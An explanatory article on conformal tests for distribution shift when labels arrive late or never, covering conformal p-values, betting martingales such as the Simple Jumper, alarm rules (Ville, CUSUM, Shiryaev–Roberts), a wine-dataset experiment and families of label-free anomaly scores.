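# Conformal tests for distribution shift on unlabelled input streams, with labels that arrive late or never

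## What can be tested when inputs arrive without labels?

A conformal test for distribution shift monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when newer observations stop resembling older ones. It grew out of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to the output of any machine-learning model by ranking each new case among earlier ones. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published the first such test in 2003, and Microsoft has since used the idea in an Azure module for detecting anomalies in time series, as Vovk notes in *Testing randomness* (2019). The main application is monitoring deployed models. A model learns from past pairs of an input x, which it receives, and a label y, the true outcome it tries to predict. Its past accuracy is a guide to its future accuracy only while new pairs resemble the old ones. In many deployments, the inputs arrive immediately but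 the labels arrive late or never, so a monitor has only the inputs to work with.

The US Veterans Health Administration runs a model whose inputs arrive well before most of their labels. Its Care Assessment Needs score, a logistic regression, estimates the chance that a patient will enter hospital or die within 90 days, and the agency recalculates it every week for more than five million veterans. On the day of a run, staff can see every input, including ages, blood pressures, albumin results, and counts of office visits and telephone consultations, but none of the outcomes. If a patient enters hospital in the second week, staff can record that label early, but they cannot record "no event" for anyone until day 90. About thirteen weekly runs are therefore always waiting for labels, and the labels that arrive early are all admissions or deaths.

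Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed this score across 27.8 million observations, pairing each December's scores with the outcomes known the following March. Between the December 2016 and December 2020 scores, the share of patients flagged as high-risk who were later hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, though overall accuracy barely changed. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, most of them in the last year of the study, when the pandemic changed how veterans used clinics, laboratories and the telephone. These shifts appeared in the records about three months before the matching outcomes did.

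### Three kinds of shift

The probability of seeing a particular input together with a particular label factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and much of the literature define each kind of shift as a change in one factor while the factor paired with it stays fixed. A toy version of the hospital model, with invented numbers, shows the differences. For each of 1,000 patients, x records only whether the patient had a hospital stay in the past year, and y records whether an event follows within 90 days.

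In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Here the share of patients with a recent stay rises from 20% to 40%, but the risks within the two groups remain 60% and 10%.

| | Before: event | Before: no event | After: event | After: no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent stay | 120 | 80 | 240 | 160 |
| No recent stay | 80 | 720 | 60 | 540 |

The overall event rate rises from 20% to 30%, although no patient of a given kind has become any riskier.

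In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, for example if better care after discharge lowers the risk for patients with a recent stay from 60% to 30%.

| | Before: event | Before: no event | After: event | After: no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent stay | 120 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| No recent stay | 80 | 720 | 80 | 720 |

In a label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Events become half as common, but the recent-stay group still makes up 60% of the patients who have an event and 10% of those who don't.

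| | Before: event | Before: no event | After: event | After: no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent stay | 120 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| No recent stay | 80 | 720 | 40 | 810 |

Without labels, an observer can see only the row totals. These change from 200 and 800 to 400 and 600 under the covariate shift, and to 150 and 850 under the label shift. Under the concept shift they stay at 200 and 800, which makes it the simplest example of a shift that no score computed from inputs alone can detect.

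The three categories overlap. In the label-shift table, the risk for a patient with a recent stay drops from 60% to 40%, so P(y | x) has changed as well. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle. In practice, the choice between them usually depends on which factor one is willing to assume fixed. Some definitions of concept shift require P(x) to stay fixed, while others, including the one used here, cover any change in P(y | x). *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) uses the term for a change in P(x | y). That definition suits diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms, because it separates a new flu strain that changes the symptoms from an epidemic that changes how common flu is.

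The category of a shift does not show whether it does harm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. An influx of young adults is a covariate shift, but it is benign because the training data contain plenty of young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. An influx of patients much older than any in the training data is also a covariate shift, but a dangerous one. A new microbe that is unusually severe in children is a concept shift.

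The input in these definitions is the recorded input, which can change even when the world stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If a failed database join replaces some users' activity counts with zeros, P(x) shifts. P(y | x) also shifts, because many of the users now recorded as inactive are in fact active and likely to stay.

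Real shifts can be hard to classify even when all the labels are available. In the veterans' data, the inputs changed and the outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Retraining the model without the inputs linked to the drift did not lessen the decline in performance, and Kolla and colleagues did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

### Four label regimes

A monitor's options depend on the label lag, the time between an input's arrival and the arrival of its label. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) call this lag verification latency and use it to sort streams. In the immediate regime, every input gets its label one step later, and many methods for learning from streams rely on this. In the late regime, every label arrives after a longer but finite delay; for example,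 a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. In the partial regime, some inputs never get a label, usually because labelling requires money or expert time. In the "never" regime, no input gets a label after deployment, so the lag is infinite. The survey describes streams that have labels only at the start, enough to train a model but not to check it afterwards.

A stream's labels can be late, incomplete or both. In fraud detection, for example, a bank may confirm a case only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a chargeback, and some frauds presumably never come to light.

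*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of late labels in a simulation of a mental-health classifier. A detector raised an alarm when the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the detector fired shortly after the model began to degrade. The experiment then delayed labels by a week, a month and a year (4, 18 and 219 steps of the simulation). The detector could not fire until the labels arrived, and with delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired before the simulation ended.

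One option is to estimate accuracy without labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that purely label-free methods of this kind can bound their false alarms only by assuming that the model's stated probabilities are well calibrated, and a shift may break that calibration. A test can address the narrower question of whether the inputs themselves have changed without assuming anything about the model.

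### The hypothesis of no shift

The test measures evidence against the null hypothesis that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is equally probable. Independent draws from any one fixed distribution are exchangeable, so the test doesn't need a model of normal inputs.

Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independent sampling. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives the example of two coin tosses that come out heads-heads or tails-tails with probability 0.10 each, and heads-tails or tails-heads with probability 0.40 each. Swapping the tosses leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the tosses are exchangeable, but they are not independent. The difference nearly disappears for infinite sequences, because de Finetti's theorem says that every exchangeable infinite sequence behaves as if a distribution had been picked at random and the terms then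 drawn independently from it. Monitoring can rely on the fact that a stream of any length that violates exchangeability also violates the assumption of independent draws from one distribution.

The hypothesis that the inputs are exchangeable is still strict. A slow trend, a winter flu season or a weekly rhythm in clinic visits violates it. So does a file that lists the same five million veterans every week, because each patient's record resembles that patient's record from the week before. An alarm can therefore correctly signal a violation of exchangeability that is of no practical interest. If the pairs (x, y) are exchangeable, the inputs are too, but the inputs can be exchangeable even when the pairs are not.

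### The conformal p-value

Inputs may be images or patient records with hundreds of fields, so the test first reduces each one to a score, a number that measures how unusual it is. A label-free score uses only the input x. One such score is the distance from x to the nearest input in the training data, which *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) applies to measurements of wines.

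The conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as large as the newest one, with ties broken at random. If n scores have arrived, G of them exceed the newest and E of them equal it (the newest counts itself), then

p = (G + θE) / n

where θ is a fresh random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose the first nine scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.9, 0.6, 2.7, 1.4, 0.9, 2.3 and 1.2, and the tenth is 2.3. One score is larger, so G = 1. Two are equal, the eighth and the tenth itself, so E = 2. If θ comes out as 0.4, then p = (1 + 0.8)/10 = 0.18. Only ranks matter. Had the tenth score been 3 or 3,000, p would have fallen somewhere between 0 and 0.1 in either case.

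If the stream is exchangeable, successive p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The independence is more surprising than the uniformity, because each p-value is computed using all the data behind the previous ones.

The tutorial's picture of a bag of tiles explains why the p-values are uniform and independent. Joe writes each observed value on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill, who can see the values but not the order in which they came. Under exchangeability, Bill's probabilities for the order are the same as if the tiles were drawn at random one by one, from the last observation back to the first. Every tile is equally likely to have been the last, so the rank of the newest score is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n, and θ spreads these n possibilities evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Knowing which tile was last gives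 no information about the order of the remaining tiles. The previous p-value depends only on that order, so it is independent of the newest one. Three distinct scores are few enough to check this by counting. They have six possible orders. The third score can have any of three ranks among all three, the second either of two ranks among the first two, and each of the six combinations occurs in exactly one order.

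*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the general statement. The proof requires that the score treat the observations symmetrically, regardless of their order, and that each new observation be added to the pool used for later comparisons. Comparing every new score with one fixed reference set instead makes the p-values dependent, which requires a different correction. The proof does not depend on the quality of the score. A constant score, for example, gives G = 0 and E = n at every step, so p equals θ, which is uniform but carries no information about a shift. With a bad score, the test loses power to detect a shift but keeps its false-alarm guarantee.

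### Betting against uniformity

A run of small p-values is evidence that the inputs have become unusual, and betting is a way to add that evidence up. A gambler starts with wealth 1. Before each p-value appears, she chooses a number e from −1, 0 and 1, and her wealth is then multiplied by

1 + e(p − 0.5)

With e = −1, the bettor bets on small p-values, so her wealth is multiplied by a factor of 1.5 at p = 0, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.5 at p = 1. With e = 1 she bets on large p-values, and with e = 0 she does not bet. If there is no shift, p is uniform and averages 0.5, so the factor averages exactly 1 whichever e she chooses, and the game is fair. Her wealth over time is a test martingale. Complete betting algorithms divide her money among the three choices of e and move it between them as the p-values arrive.

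The bettor may choose the betting function e using earlier p-values but not the raw inputs. This restriction is necessary because, as Vovk notes, a bettor who sees the raw observations has no non-trivial fair bet. Her bet would have to be fair under every possible distribution at once, including those that put all their probability on a single value, and the only such bet always returns exactly the stake.

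Suppose the inputs shift and every new p-value comes out at 0.05. With e = −1, each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. The wealth reaches about 86 after twelve steps and passes 100 on the thirteenth, at about 125. If the shift is milder and the p-values scatter evenly between 0 and 0.5, the same bet needs about 22 steps to reach 100.

To turn wealth into an alarm, we need to know how often a gambler gets rich by luck. By Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c if there is no shift. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs. To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting the moment she reaches c. The game is fair, so her average wealth at any later date is still 1. If she reaches c with probability q, those cases alone contribute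 at least q × c to the average, so q can't exceed 1/c.

The guarantee can delay detection of a shift that comes late. Average wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky paths grow very large, while the typical path shrinks. A gambler who keeps e = −1 through a period without shift typically loses about 4.4% of her wealth per step and has around a hundredth of it left after 100 steps. She must win back what she lost before she can signal a shift. Some monitors therefore use a weaker guarantee. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, contrast Ville's guarantee with control of the average run length, which sets a minimum expected time to a false alarm but allows an eventual false alarm to be certain.

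### Why repeated ordinary tests fall short

A standard two-sample test with a 5% threshold limits the false-alarm probability to 5% for a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Comparing each week's inputs with last year's, and raising an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, adds another chance of a false alarm every week. If the weekly results were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and even a 1% threshold would give 41%. If all the data so far are pooled and retested each week, false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives this inflation of false alarms as a reason why fixed-sample tests suit streams badly.

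Monitoring many inputs separately makes the problem worse. The mental-health simulation also included a label-free monitor, which compared each of 22 input variables with its earlier distribution at every step and flagged any that differed by more than a set amount. The monitor raised sporadic alerts from the first few steps, and these did not track the actual size of the drift.

A stricter threshold can correct the repeated test. Someone who plans 52 looks can divide the 5% allowance by 52, and someone running a monitor with no end date can shrink the allowance from look to look so that the total never exceeds 5%. Both corrections require stronger evidence at each look, and with no end date the required strength keeps increasing for as long as the model stays in service. The betting test can compare its wealth with the same threshold after every input, and evidence too weak to trigger an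 alarm one week carries over into the next.

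## How does a conformal test on inputs alone work?

A conformal test on inputs repeats the same steps for each new input. Before starting, the operator needs two batches of ordinary inputs from the period when the model worked well. Neither batch needs labels.

1. Fit the score on the first batch. If the score is the distance to the nearest training input, fitting it just means storing the batch.
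2. Score every input in the second batch, the calibration set. These scores form the initial pool.
3. When a new input arrives, compute its score and add it to the pool.
4. Compute the p-value from the new score's rank in the pool.
5. Bet on the p-value and update the wealth.
6. Raise an alarm if the wealth, or a statistic computed from it, has reached the threshold. Otherwise return to step 3.

The two batches must not overlap. Every stored input is at distance 0 from itself, so if the stored inputs also served as the calibration set, their scores would all be 0. Every new input would then look unusual, even one from the same distribution.

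Early versions of the test had no separate first batch and recomputed all the scores whenever an observation arrived. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, instead fixed the scoring rule using a separate training set. Each step then takes much less computation, and a monitor can score a batch of inputs in parallel. The pool of scores still grows as observations arrive.

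The order in which inputs enter the loop also matters. A daily pattern in the stream could trigger an unwanted alarm, so Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new inputs in randomly shuffled batches. The test then has to wait briefly for each batch to fill.

### The Simple Jumper

For step 5, Vovk and colleagues use a betting algorithm they call the Simple Jumper. It splits the gambler's money among three accounts, C₋₁, C₀ and C₁, one for each value of e. Each account starts with 1/3, so the total wealth S starts at 1. For each new p-value, the algorithm performs three operations:

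- Share: replace each account Cₑ by (1 − J)Cₑ + (J/3)S, with J = 0.01.
- Bet: multiply each account Cₑ by 1 + e(p − 0.5).
- Add up: set S to C₋₁ + C₀ + C₁.

Sharing takes 1% of every account and divides the pooled amount equally among them, which leaves the total unchanged. The bets are fair, so the wealth S is still a test martingale.

Suppose the first four p-values are 0.18, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70.

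| p-value | C₋₁ (small p) | C₀ (no bet) | C₁ (large p) | Wealth S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 0.18 | 0.440 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.636 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 1.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.887 | 0.334 | 0.077 | 1.297 |
| 0.70 | 0.706 | 0.335 | 0.096 | 1.137 |

The first p-value leaves the total at 1 because the two betting accounts hold equal amounts, so one gains what the other loses. Before the second bet, sharing changes C₋₁ from 0.440 to 0.99 × 0.440 + 0.0033 = 0.439. The bet then multiplies it by 1.45, giving 0.636. By the third p-value, most of the money is in the account that has been winning, and the total rises faster. The fourth p-value is large, so C₋₁ loses a fifth of its money and C₁ grows by a fifth.

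The gambler doesn't have to know in advance whether a shift will produce small or large p-values, but detection takes somewhat longer as a result. If every p-value is 0.05, the Simple Jumper's capital passes 100 on the 16th step, three steps later than that of a gambler who stakes everything on small p-values. Because the Simple Jumper bets on both small and large p-values, reversing the sign of the score makes no difference.

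Sharing money between accounts at the switching rate J keeps a losing account from running out. Without sharing, a long run of small p-values would nearly empty C₁, leaving it little to bet with if large p-values followed. But sharing also keeps moving money out of the winning account. *Conformal Test Martingales*, a tutorial for the Python package crepes, compares two rates on 11,613 house sales in date order, with a score that uses the sale price as the label. The Simple Jumper reached 100 at sale 7,633 with J = 0.01 and at sale 6,508 with J = 0.0001.

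The straight-line bets can also miss a change in the scores' spread. In a simulated stream of 2,000 scores in the same tutorial, the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.26 partway through, while the mean hardly moves. The new p-values bunch around 0.5, where all three betting factors are close to 1, and the Simple Jumper never reaches 100. The tutorial then replaces the straight lines with step functions, which take one value below a cut-off and another above it, and tries many cut-offs at once. With these bets, the same algorithm raises a correct alarm at observation 875.

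### Three alarm rules

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when wealth reaches a fixed threshold, which Vovk and colleagues call the Ville procedure. Losses before a shift can delay the alarm considerably. In their simulations without a shift, the Simple Jumper typically lost about 0.4% of its wealth per step, which reduces a starting wealth of 1 to about 0.02 after 1,000 steps. If a shift then multiplies the wealth by 100, it reaches only 2.

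Two older rules from industrial quality control avoid this by measuring how much the wealth has grown since some earlier time. E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") in 1954, and Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed the Shiryaev–Roberts rule in the 1960s. In the table, Sₙ is the wealth after n observations, and i runs from 0 to n − 1.

| Rule | Raise an alarm when | Guarantee if there is no shift |
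|---|---|---|
| Ville | Sₙ ≥ c | The probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/c |
| CUSUM | maxᵢ Sₙ/Sᵢ ≥ c | The mean time to an alarm is at least c |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Σᵢ Sₙ/Sᵢ ≥ c | The mean time to an alarm is at least c |

In the example above, growth from 0.02 to 2 gives a CUSUM statistic of at least 100, so the CUSUM rule would raise an alarm at c = 100, while the Ville rule would not.

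Vovk explains the Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee with an idea from finance. An investor puts one new dollar into the game before every observation. A dollar invested after step i is worth Sₙ/Sᵢ after step n, so the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the value of the whole portfolio. The game is fair, so on average the portfolio is worth what the investor has paid in, which is n dollars after n steps. If the investor cashes out when the portfolio first reaches c, it is worth at least c, so the average amount paid in by then must also be at least c. Since the investor pays in one dollar per step, the average number of steps is at least c.

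The CUSUM statistic is the largest term in that sum, so it can't reach c before the sum does, and the same lower bound applies to CUSUM. If a monitor restarts after each alarm, both rules also keep the long-run frequency of false alarms to at most one per c observations.

A bound on the mean time to a false alarm still allows some very early ones. Vovk and colleagues ran the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a threshold of c = 1,000,000 on 100,000 simulated streams without a shift. The mean time to an alarm was 1.125 million observations, slightly above c because the statistic usually overshoots the threshold. The median was only 0.78 million, and a quarter of the alarms came before 0.32 million. The threshold must also suit the volume of observations, since a health system that scores five million patients a week could expect several false alarms a week at c = 1,000,000.

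For CUSUM the bound is very conservative. With a threshold of 400,000, it guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least 400,000 observations, but in the simulations only 820 of 100,000 streams raised an alarm within the first million. Such simulations take little compute and apply to any exchangeable stream, because the p-values are uniform whatever the inputs look like. An operator can therefore choose a threshold by running the betting algorithm on uniform random numbers. Classical CUSUM assumes that the distributions before and after the change are both known. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2024) constructs a conformal version whose wealth behaves exactly like the classical statistic when there is no change, so thresholds from the older literature can be reused.

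The Ville rule works best early, before the gambler has lost much, and CUSUM works better later. Vovk and colleagues also tried a rising CUSUM threshold, equal to 4n after n observations, and found a false-alarm probability below 1% over a million observations. They calculate that this version starts to work better than a Ville threshold of 100 after about 900 observations.

To decide when to retrain a model, they propose running both kinds of rule on three martingales. They split the training data into three parts, fit each martingale's score on two of them and calibrate it on the third. Retraining starts when two of the three martingales raise an alarm. If each has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm under a given rule, the expected number of false alarms among the three is at most 0.03, so the chance of two or more is at most 1.5%. With a Ville rule and a CUSUM rule used together, the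 chance of retraining on a false alarm is at most 3%.

Long streams also cause a numerical problem. Just before the 200,000th simulated observation, the wealth became too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic began to rise for no good reason. The remedy is to update the CUSUM statistic γ and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic ψ from their previous values, and to reset S to 1 from time to time:

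γₙ = (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) × max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

ψₙ = (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) × (ψₙ₋₁ + 1)

### The Wine Quality experiment

Vovk and colleagues compared scores and alarm rules on a public dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. Each input is a set of eleven measurements of a wine, such as alcohol and residual sugar. The label is a quality grade from 0 to 10, and most wines get between 4 and 7.

Each of the 1,000 runs used random draws of 1,000 white wines for training, another 1,000 white wines for calibration and 1,000 red wines for the stream after the change. The Simple Jumper, with J = 0.01, bet on the calibration wines first and then on the red ones. The detection delay is the number of red wines up to and including the one that triggered the alarm.

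The label-free score was the distance from a wine's measurements to those of the nearest training wine. The other nine scores compared the true grade y with the prediction ŷ of one of four models: a neural network, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a nearest-neighbour model and support vector regression. Most used the signed error y − ŷ or its absolute value. F(y) was the share of the forest's trees that predicted a grade no higher than the true one. The table gives median delays, with lower and upper quartiles in brackets; ∞ means no alarm.

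| Score | Ville, c = 10² | CUSUM, c = 10⁴ | Shiryaev–Roberts, c = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance (no labels) | 29 [26, 32] | 29 [27, 31] | 27 [25, 29] |
| Signed error, neural network | 55 [44, 72] | 55 [45, 72] | 51 [42, 67] |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 [56, 87] | 68 [57, 85] | 64 [52, 80] |
| Absolute error, neural network | 88 [62, 143] | 88 [62, 142] | 81 [58, 130] |
| Signed error, nearest neighbour | 92 [69, 138] | 93 [70, 137] | 86 [65, 126] |
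| Signed error, support vectors | 156 [100, 294] | 156 [102, 297] | 142 [94, 270] |
| Absolute error, nearest neighbour | 192 [114, 416] | 188 [115, 412] | 172 [106, 342] |
| F(y), random forest | 199 [133, 375] | 196 [135, 373] | 177 [123, 333] |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 [131, 538] | 221 [130, 501] | 203 [119, 450] |
| Absolute error, support vectors | 720 [300, ∞] | 721 [303, ∞] | 562 [272, ∞] |

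The choice of score matters far more here than the choice of rule. Under the Ville rule, the label-free score detected the shift after a median of 29 red wines, compared with 55 for the best label-based score. Its delays also varied the least, with half of them between 26 and 32.

The three columns are similar partly because of the set-up. After 1,000 white wines, the wealth is typically around 0.02, so by a rough calculation the CUSUM threshold corresponds to a wealth somewhat below 200 and the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold to about 80. Both are close to the Ville threshold of 100. After a much longer quiet period, the Ville rule would have been much slower than the other two.

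A delay of 29 is also close to the shortest these bets allow. Wealth must grow about 5,000-fold to get from 0.02 to 100, and it can grow by at most 50% per step, so this takes at least 22 steps even if every red wine gets the most extreme p-value possible. Resetting the wealth to 1 at the end of the calibration set, as Vovk and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper, would reduce this minimum by about ten steps.

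The experiment suits an input test very well because red and white wines differ in their chemistry, and the nearest distance uses all eleven measurements. The change is also abrupt and complete, since every wine after the changepoint is red. A prediction error reacts only to the part of the change that makes the model's grades less accurate. It is also noisy, because even on white wines the best models missed the true grade by about 0.45 on average.

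Other shifts would give a different ranking. If tasters began to grade the same kinds of wine more harshly, the signed errors would change but the distances would not. A partial change in the inputs would be much harder to detect. Suppose only one wine in ten were red, and each red wine got a p-value near 0. A gambler who stakes everything on small p-values typically keeps about 67% of her wealth over nine white wines, and the red wine multiplies what remains by 1.5. She roughly breaks even, so she might never raise an alarm. With smaller bets, her wealth could still grow, but slowly.

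The label-based delays carry information about the model that the distance score lacks. The neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines, and its errors also triggered the fastest label-based alarms. The distance score would have given the same delay for all four models, regardless of how much accuracy each one lost. But the experiment supplied every label immediately. In a deployment, the label-based alarms would come later by the whole label lag, so the gap between 29 and 55 would understate how much earlier the input test raises its alarm.

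### From labelled to unlabelled streams

The first conformal test martingales used labels. An early demonstration used 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The score compared an image's distance to the nearest image of the same digit with its distance to the nearest image of any other digit. Vovk reports that the gambler's wealth reached 4.7 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order and ended at 0.014 after a random shuffle.

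Shen-Shyang Ho and Harry Wechsler, computer scientists at George Mason University, turned the idea into a method for finding changes in data streams. In *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2005), they multiplied the wealth by 0.92 × p^(−0.08) at each step, so the wealth grows when p is below about 0.35. They took their scores from a support vector machine, a classifier trained on labelled examples. On a stream of postal digits in which the set of digits changed three times, the test found the changes after 45, 99 and 62 observations and raised one false alarm. The paper lists unlabelled streams as future work.

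Two years later, Ho and Wechsler's *Detecting Changes in Unlabeled Data Streams using Martingale* replaced the classifier with clustering. George Mason Intellectual Properties' patent on the method, *Data stream change detector*, defines the score as the distance from an observation to the centre of all the observations so far. The algorithm recomputes the centre and every score at each step. After an alarm, it discards the old data, resets the wealth to 1 and builds a new centre from the next 50 observations.

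Ho and Wechsler used this test to find cuts between shots in four videos. One martingale monitored the colours in each frame and another monitored the edges, and an alarm from either counted as a detection. On three of the four videos, the method achieved the best balance between missed and false detections, even though Ho and Wechsler had tuned the competing methods for their best results. The threshold of 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% for each martingale, or 10% for the pair, but only if the frames are exchangeable. That is doubtful here, because neighbouring frames resemble each other even within a single shot.

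*A Martingale Framework for Detecting Changes in Data Streams by Testing Exchangeability* (Ho and Wechsler, 2010) brought the classification, clustering and regression versions together. Volkhonskiy and colleagues then compared conformal tests with classical change detectors on simulated streams whose mean shifted. At the same level of false alarms, the conformal tests took about as long on average to detect the change as methods that knew approximately the distributions before and after it. They were not significantly slower than the optimal methods, which had to know both distributions exactly.

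## Which scores can be computed without labels?

Most label-free scores measure one of five things: distance from stored inputs, distance from a centre, probability density, how badly an input fits a network trained only on normal inputs, or the deployed model's uncertainty. All have the same false-alarm guarantee, as long as the score meets one condition. They differ in the resources they need and the shifts they can detect.

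### The condition a score must meet

Every score in a comparison must come from the same rule. An operator can ensure this by fitting the rule on a separate first batch, as in the procedure above, and then leaving it unchanged. The early versions of the test instead used a rule that draws on the stream itself but treats all the observations in the comparison symmetrically. For example, Volkhonskiy and colleagues describe a rule that scores each observation by its average distance to its nearest neighbours among all the others.

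The guarantee fails if the score function keeps learning from the stream but the monitor doesn't recompute old scores. Suppose each input is a time of day, drawn uniformly from the 24 hours. The score is the gap between the new time and the nearest stored time, and the monitor then adds the new time to the store. The average gap is 6 hours with one stored time, 1.2 hours with nine, and about 7 minutes with 99. New scores therefore tend to be smaller than old ones, even though the distribution of inputs has not changed. The p-values soon average about 0.69 instead of 0.5, and by a rough calculation, a gambler who bets on large p-values typically passes a wealth of 100 after about 35 inputs. Either freezing the store before the test starts or recomputing every gap at every step would fix this.

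Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found the same fault in a monitor for time-series forecasts. Its scores were forecast errors, which need labels, scaled by a noise estimate that kept updating from the stream. In a simulation without drift, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1 as the estimate settled, and this rise triggered false alarms. Even when Han and colleagues shuffled the stream to make it exchangeable, the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. With updating switched off, it raised alarms in one run. Lengthening the warm-up period in the simulation from 500 steps to 2,000 also removed the alarms, because the estimate had settled before the betting began.

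Some off-the-shelf detectors violate the condition without making it obvious. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, name five from the PyOD library, including COPOD and ECOD, whose scores do not come from a fixed function after training. An operator can also break the condition by trying several scores on the live stream and keeping the one that reacts most. If the score uses the deployed model's outputs, retraining the model changes the score, so the operator has to rescore the calibration set and start a new test.

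### Five families of scores

In the table, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training inputs, and x̂ is a network's reconstruction of x. φ(x) is the output of a network trained to map normal inputs close to a centre c, and f_y(x) is the deployed classifier's probability for class y. The last column leaves out the ranking, which takes little compute.

| Score | Formula | Work per new input |
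|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Average distance from x to its k nearest stored inputs | One distance for every stored input |
| Mahalanobis distance | (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) | About d² multiplications for d fields |
| Density | −log p(x) | One pass through a generative model |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | One pass through an encoder and a decoder |
| One-class network | ‖φ(x) − c‖² | One pass through a network |
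| Classifier entropy | −Σ f_y(x) log f_y(x) | Almost none, since the classifier has already run |

A **nearest-neighbour score** measures how far an input lies from familiar ones, but not in which direction. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, and it gave the fastest alarms in the Wine Quality experiment. Its results depend on units, so an income in dollars will outweigh an age in years unless the operator rescales both. Irrelevant fields also make a shift harder to detect. With 100 independent fields of standard deviation 1, the squared distance between two random inputs averages 200 and typically varies by about 28. Moving one field by two standard deviations raises that average by only 4.

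Embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes in its later layers, partly solve this problem. Images with similar content usually have embeddings that are close together, even if their pixels differ. The usual distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. A score based on this distance can't reflect anything that the network has learned to leave out of its embeddings.

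**Mahalanobis distance.** This score takes correlations into account. Suppose two measurements each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean, but the first scores 4.2 because it fits the correlation, and the second scores 80 because it doesn't. The monitor stores only a mean and a matrix, though estimating the matrix takes more training inputs than there are fields. The main weakness is that the formula treats the training inputs as a single cluster. If they form two clusters, an input in the gap between them may lie at the mean and get the lowest possible score.

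**Density.** A generative model estimates how probable each input is. For images, the usual choice is a normalizing flow, a network that transforms an image x into a vector z of the same size by reversible steps. The log-density of x is the log-density of z under a standard normal distribution, plus a correction for how much the transformation stretches or compresses space. If the operator has some idea of what the change will look like, a more sensitive score is the density expected after the change divided by the density estimated before it. Volkhonskiy and colleagues used this ratio in their simulations of a shifting mean. The ratio may barely respond to a different kind of change. Plain densities fail in a stranger way, which the next subsection explains.

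**Reconstruction error and one-class scores.** An autoencoder compresses an input and tries to rebuild it. After training on normal inputs, it usually rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly, although it may rebuild a very simple unfamiliar image well. The reconstruction error adds up all the differences between the input and the rebuilt version, so a small object rebuilt badly and a faint blur over the whole image can get the same score. One-class methods learn a boundary or a centre for normal inputs directly. A one-class network could meet its training goal by mapping every input to the centre, so designers have to restrict its architecture to prevent this.

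Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, chose these two scores because nearest neighbours would have required storing the training images. They tested the scores on an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and heavy rain could cause an error of almost 11 metres, enough for a collision. They trained the scoring networks on 8,160 images with rain levels of up to 20 on a scale of 100, and used another 2,040 images for calibration. In 92 of 200 simulated drives, the rain then rose above 20. Both scores led to an alarm in all 92, on average 12 to 21 frames (about 0.6 to 1 second) later. Depending on the settings, there were false alarms in 0 to 2 of the other 108 drives.

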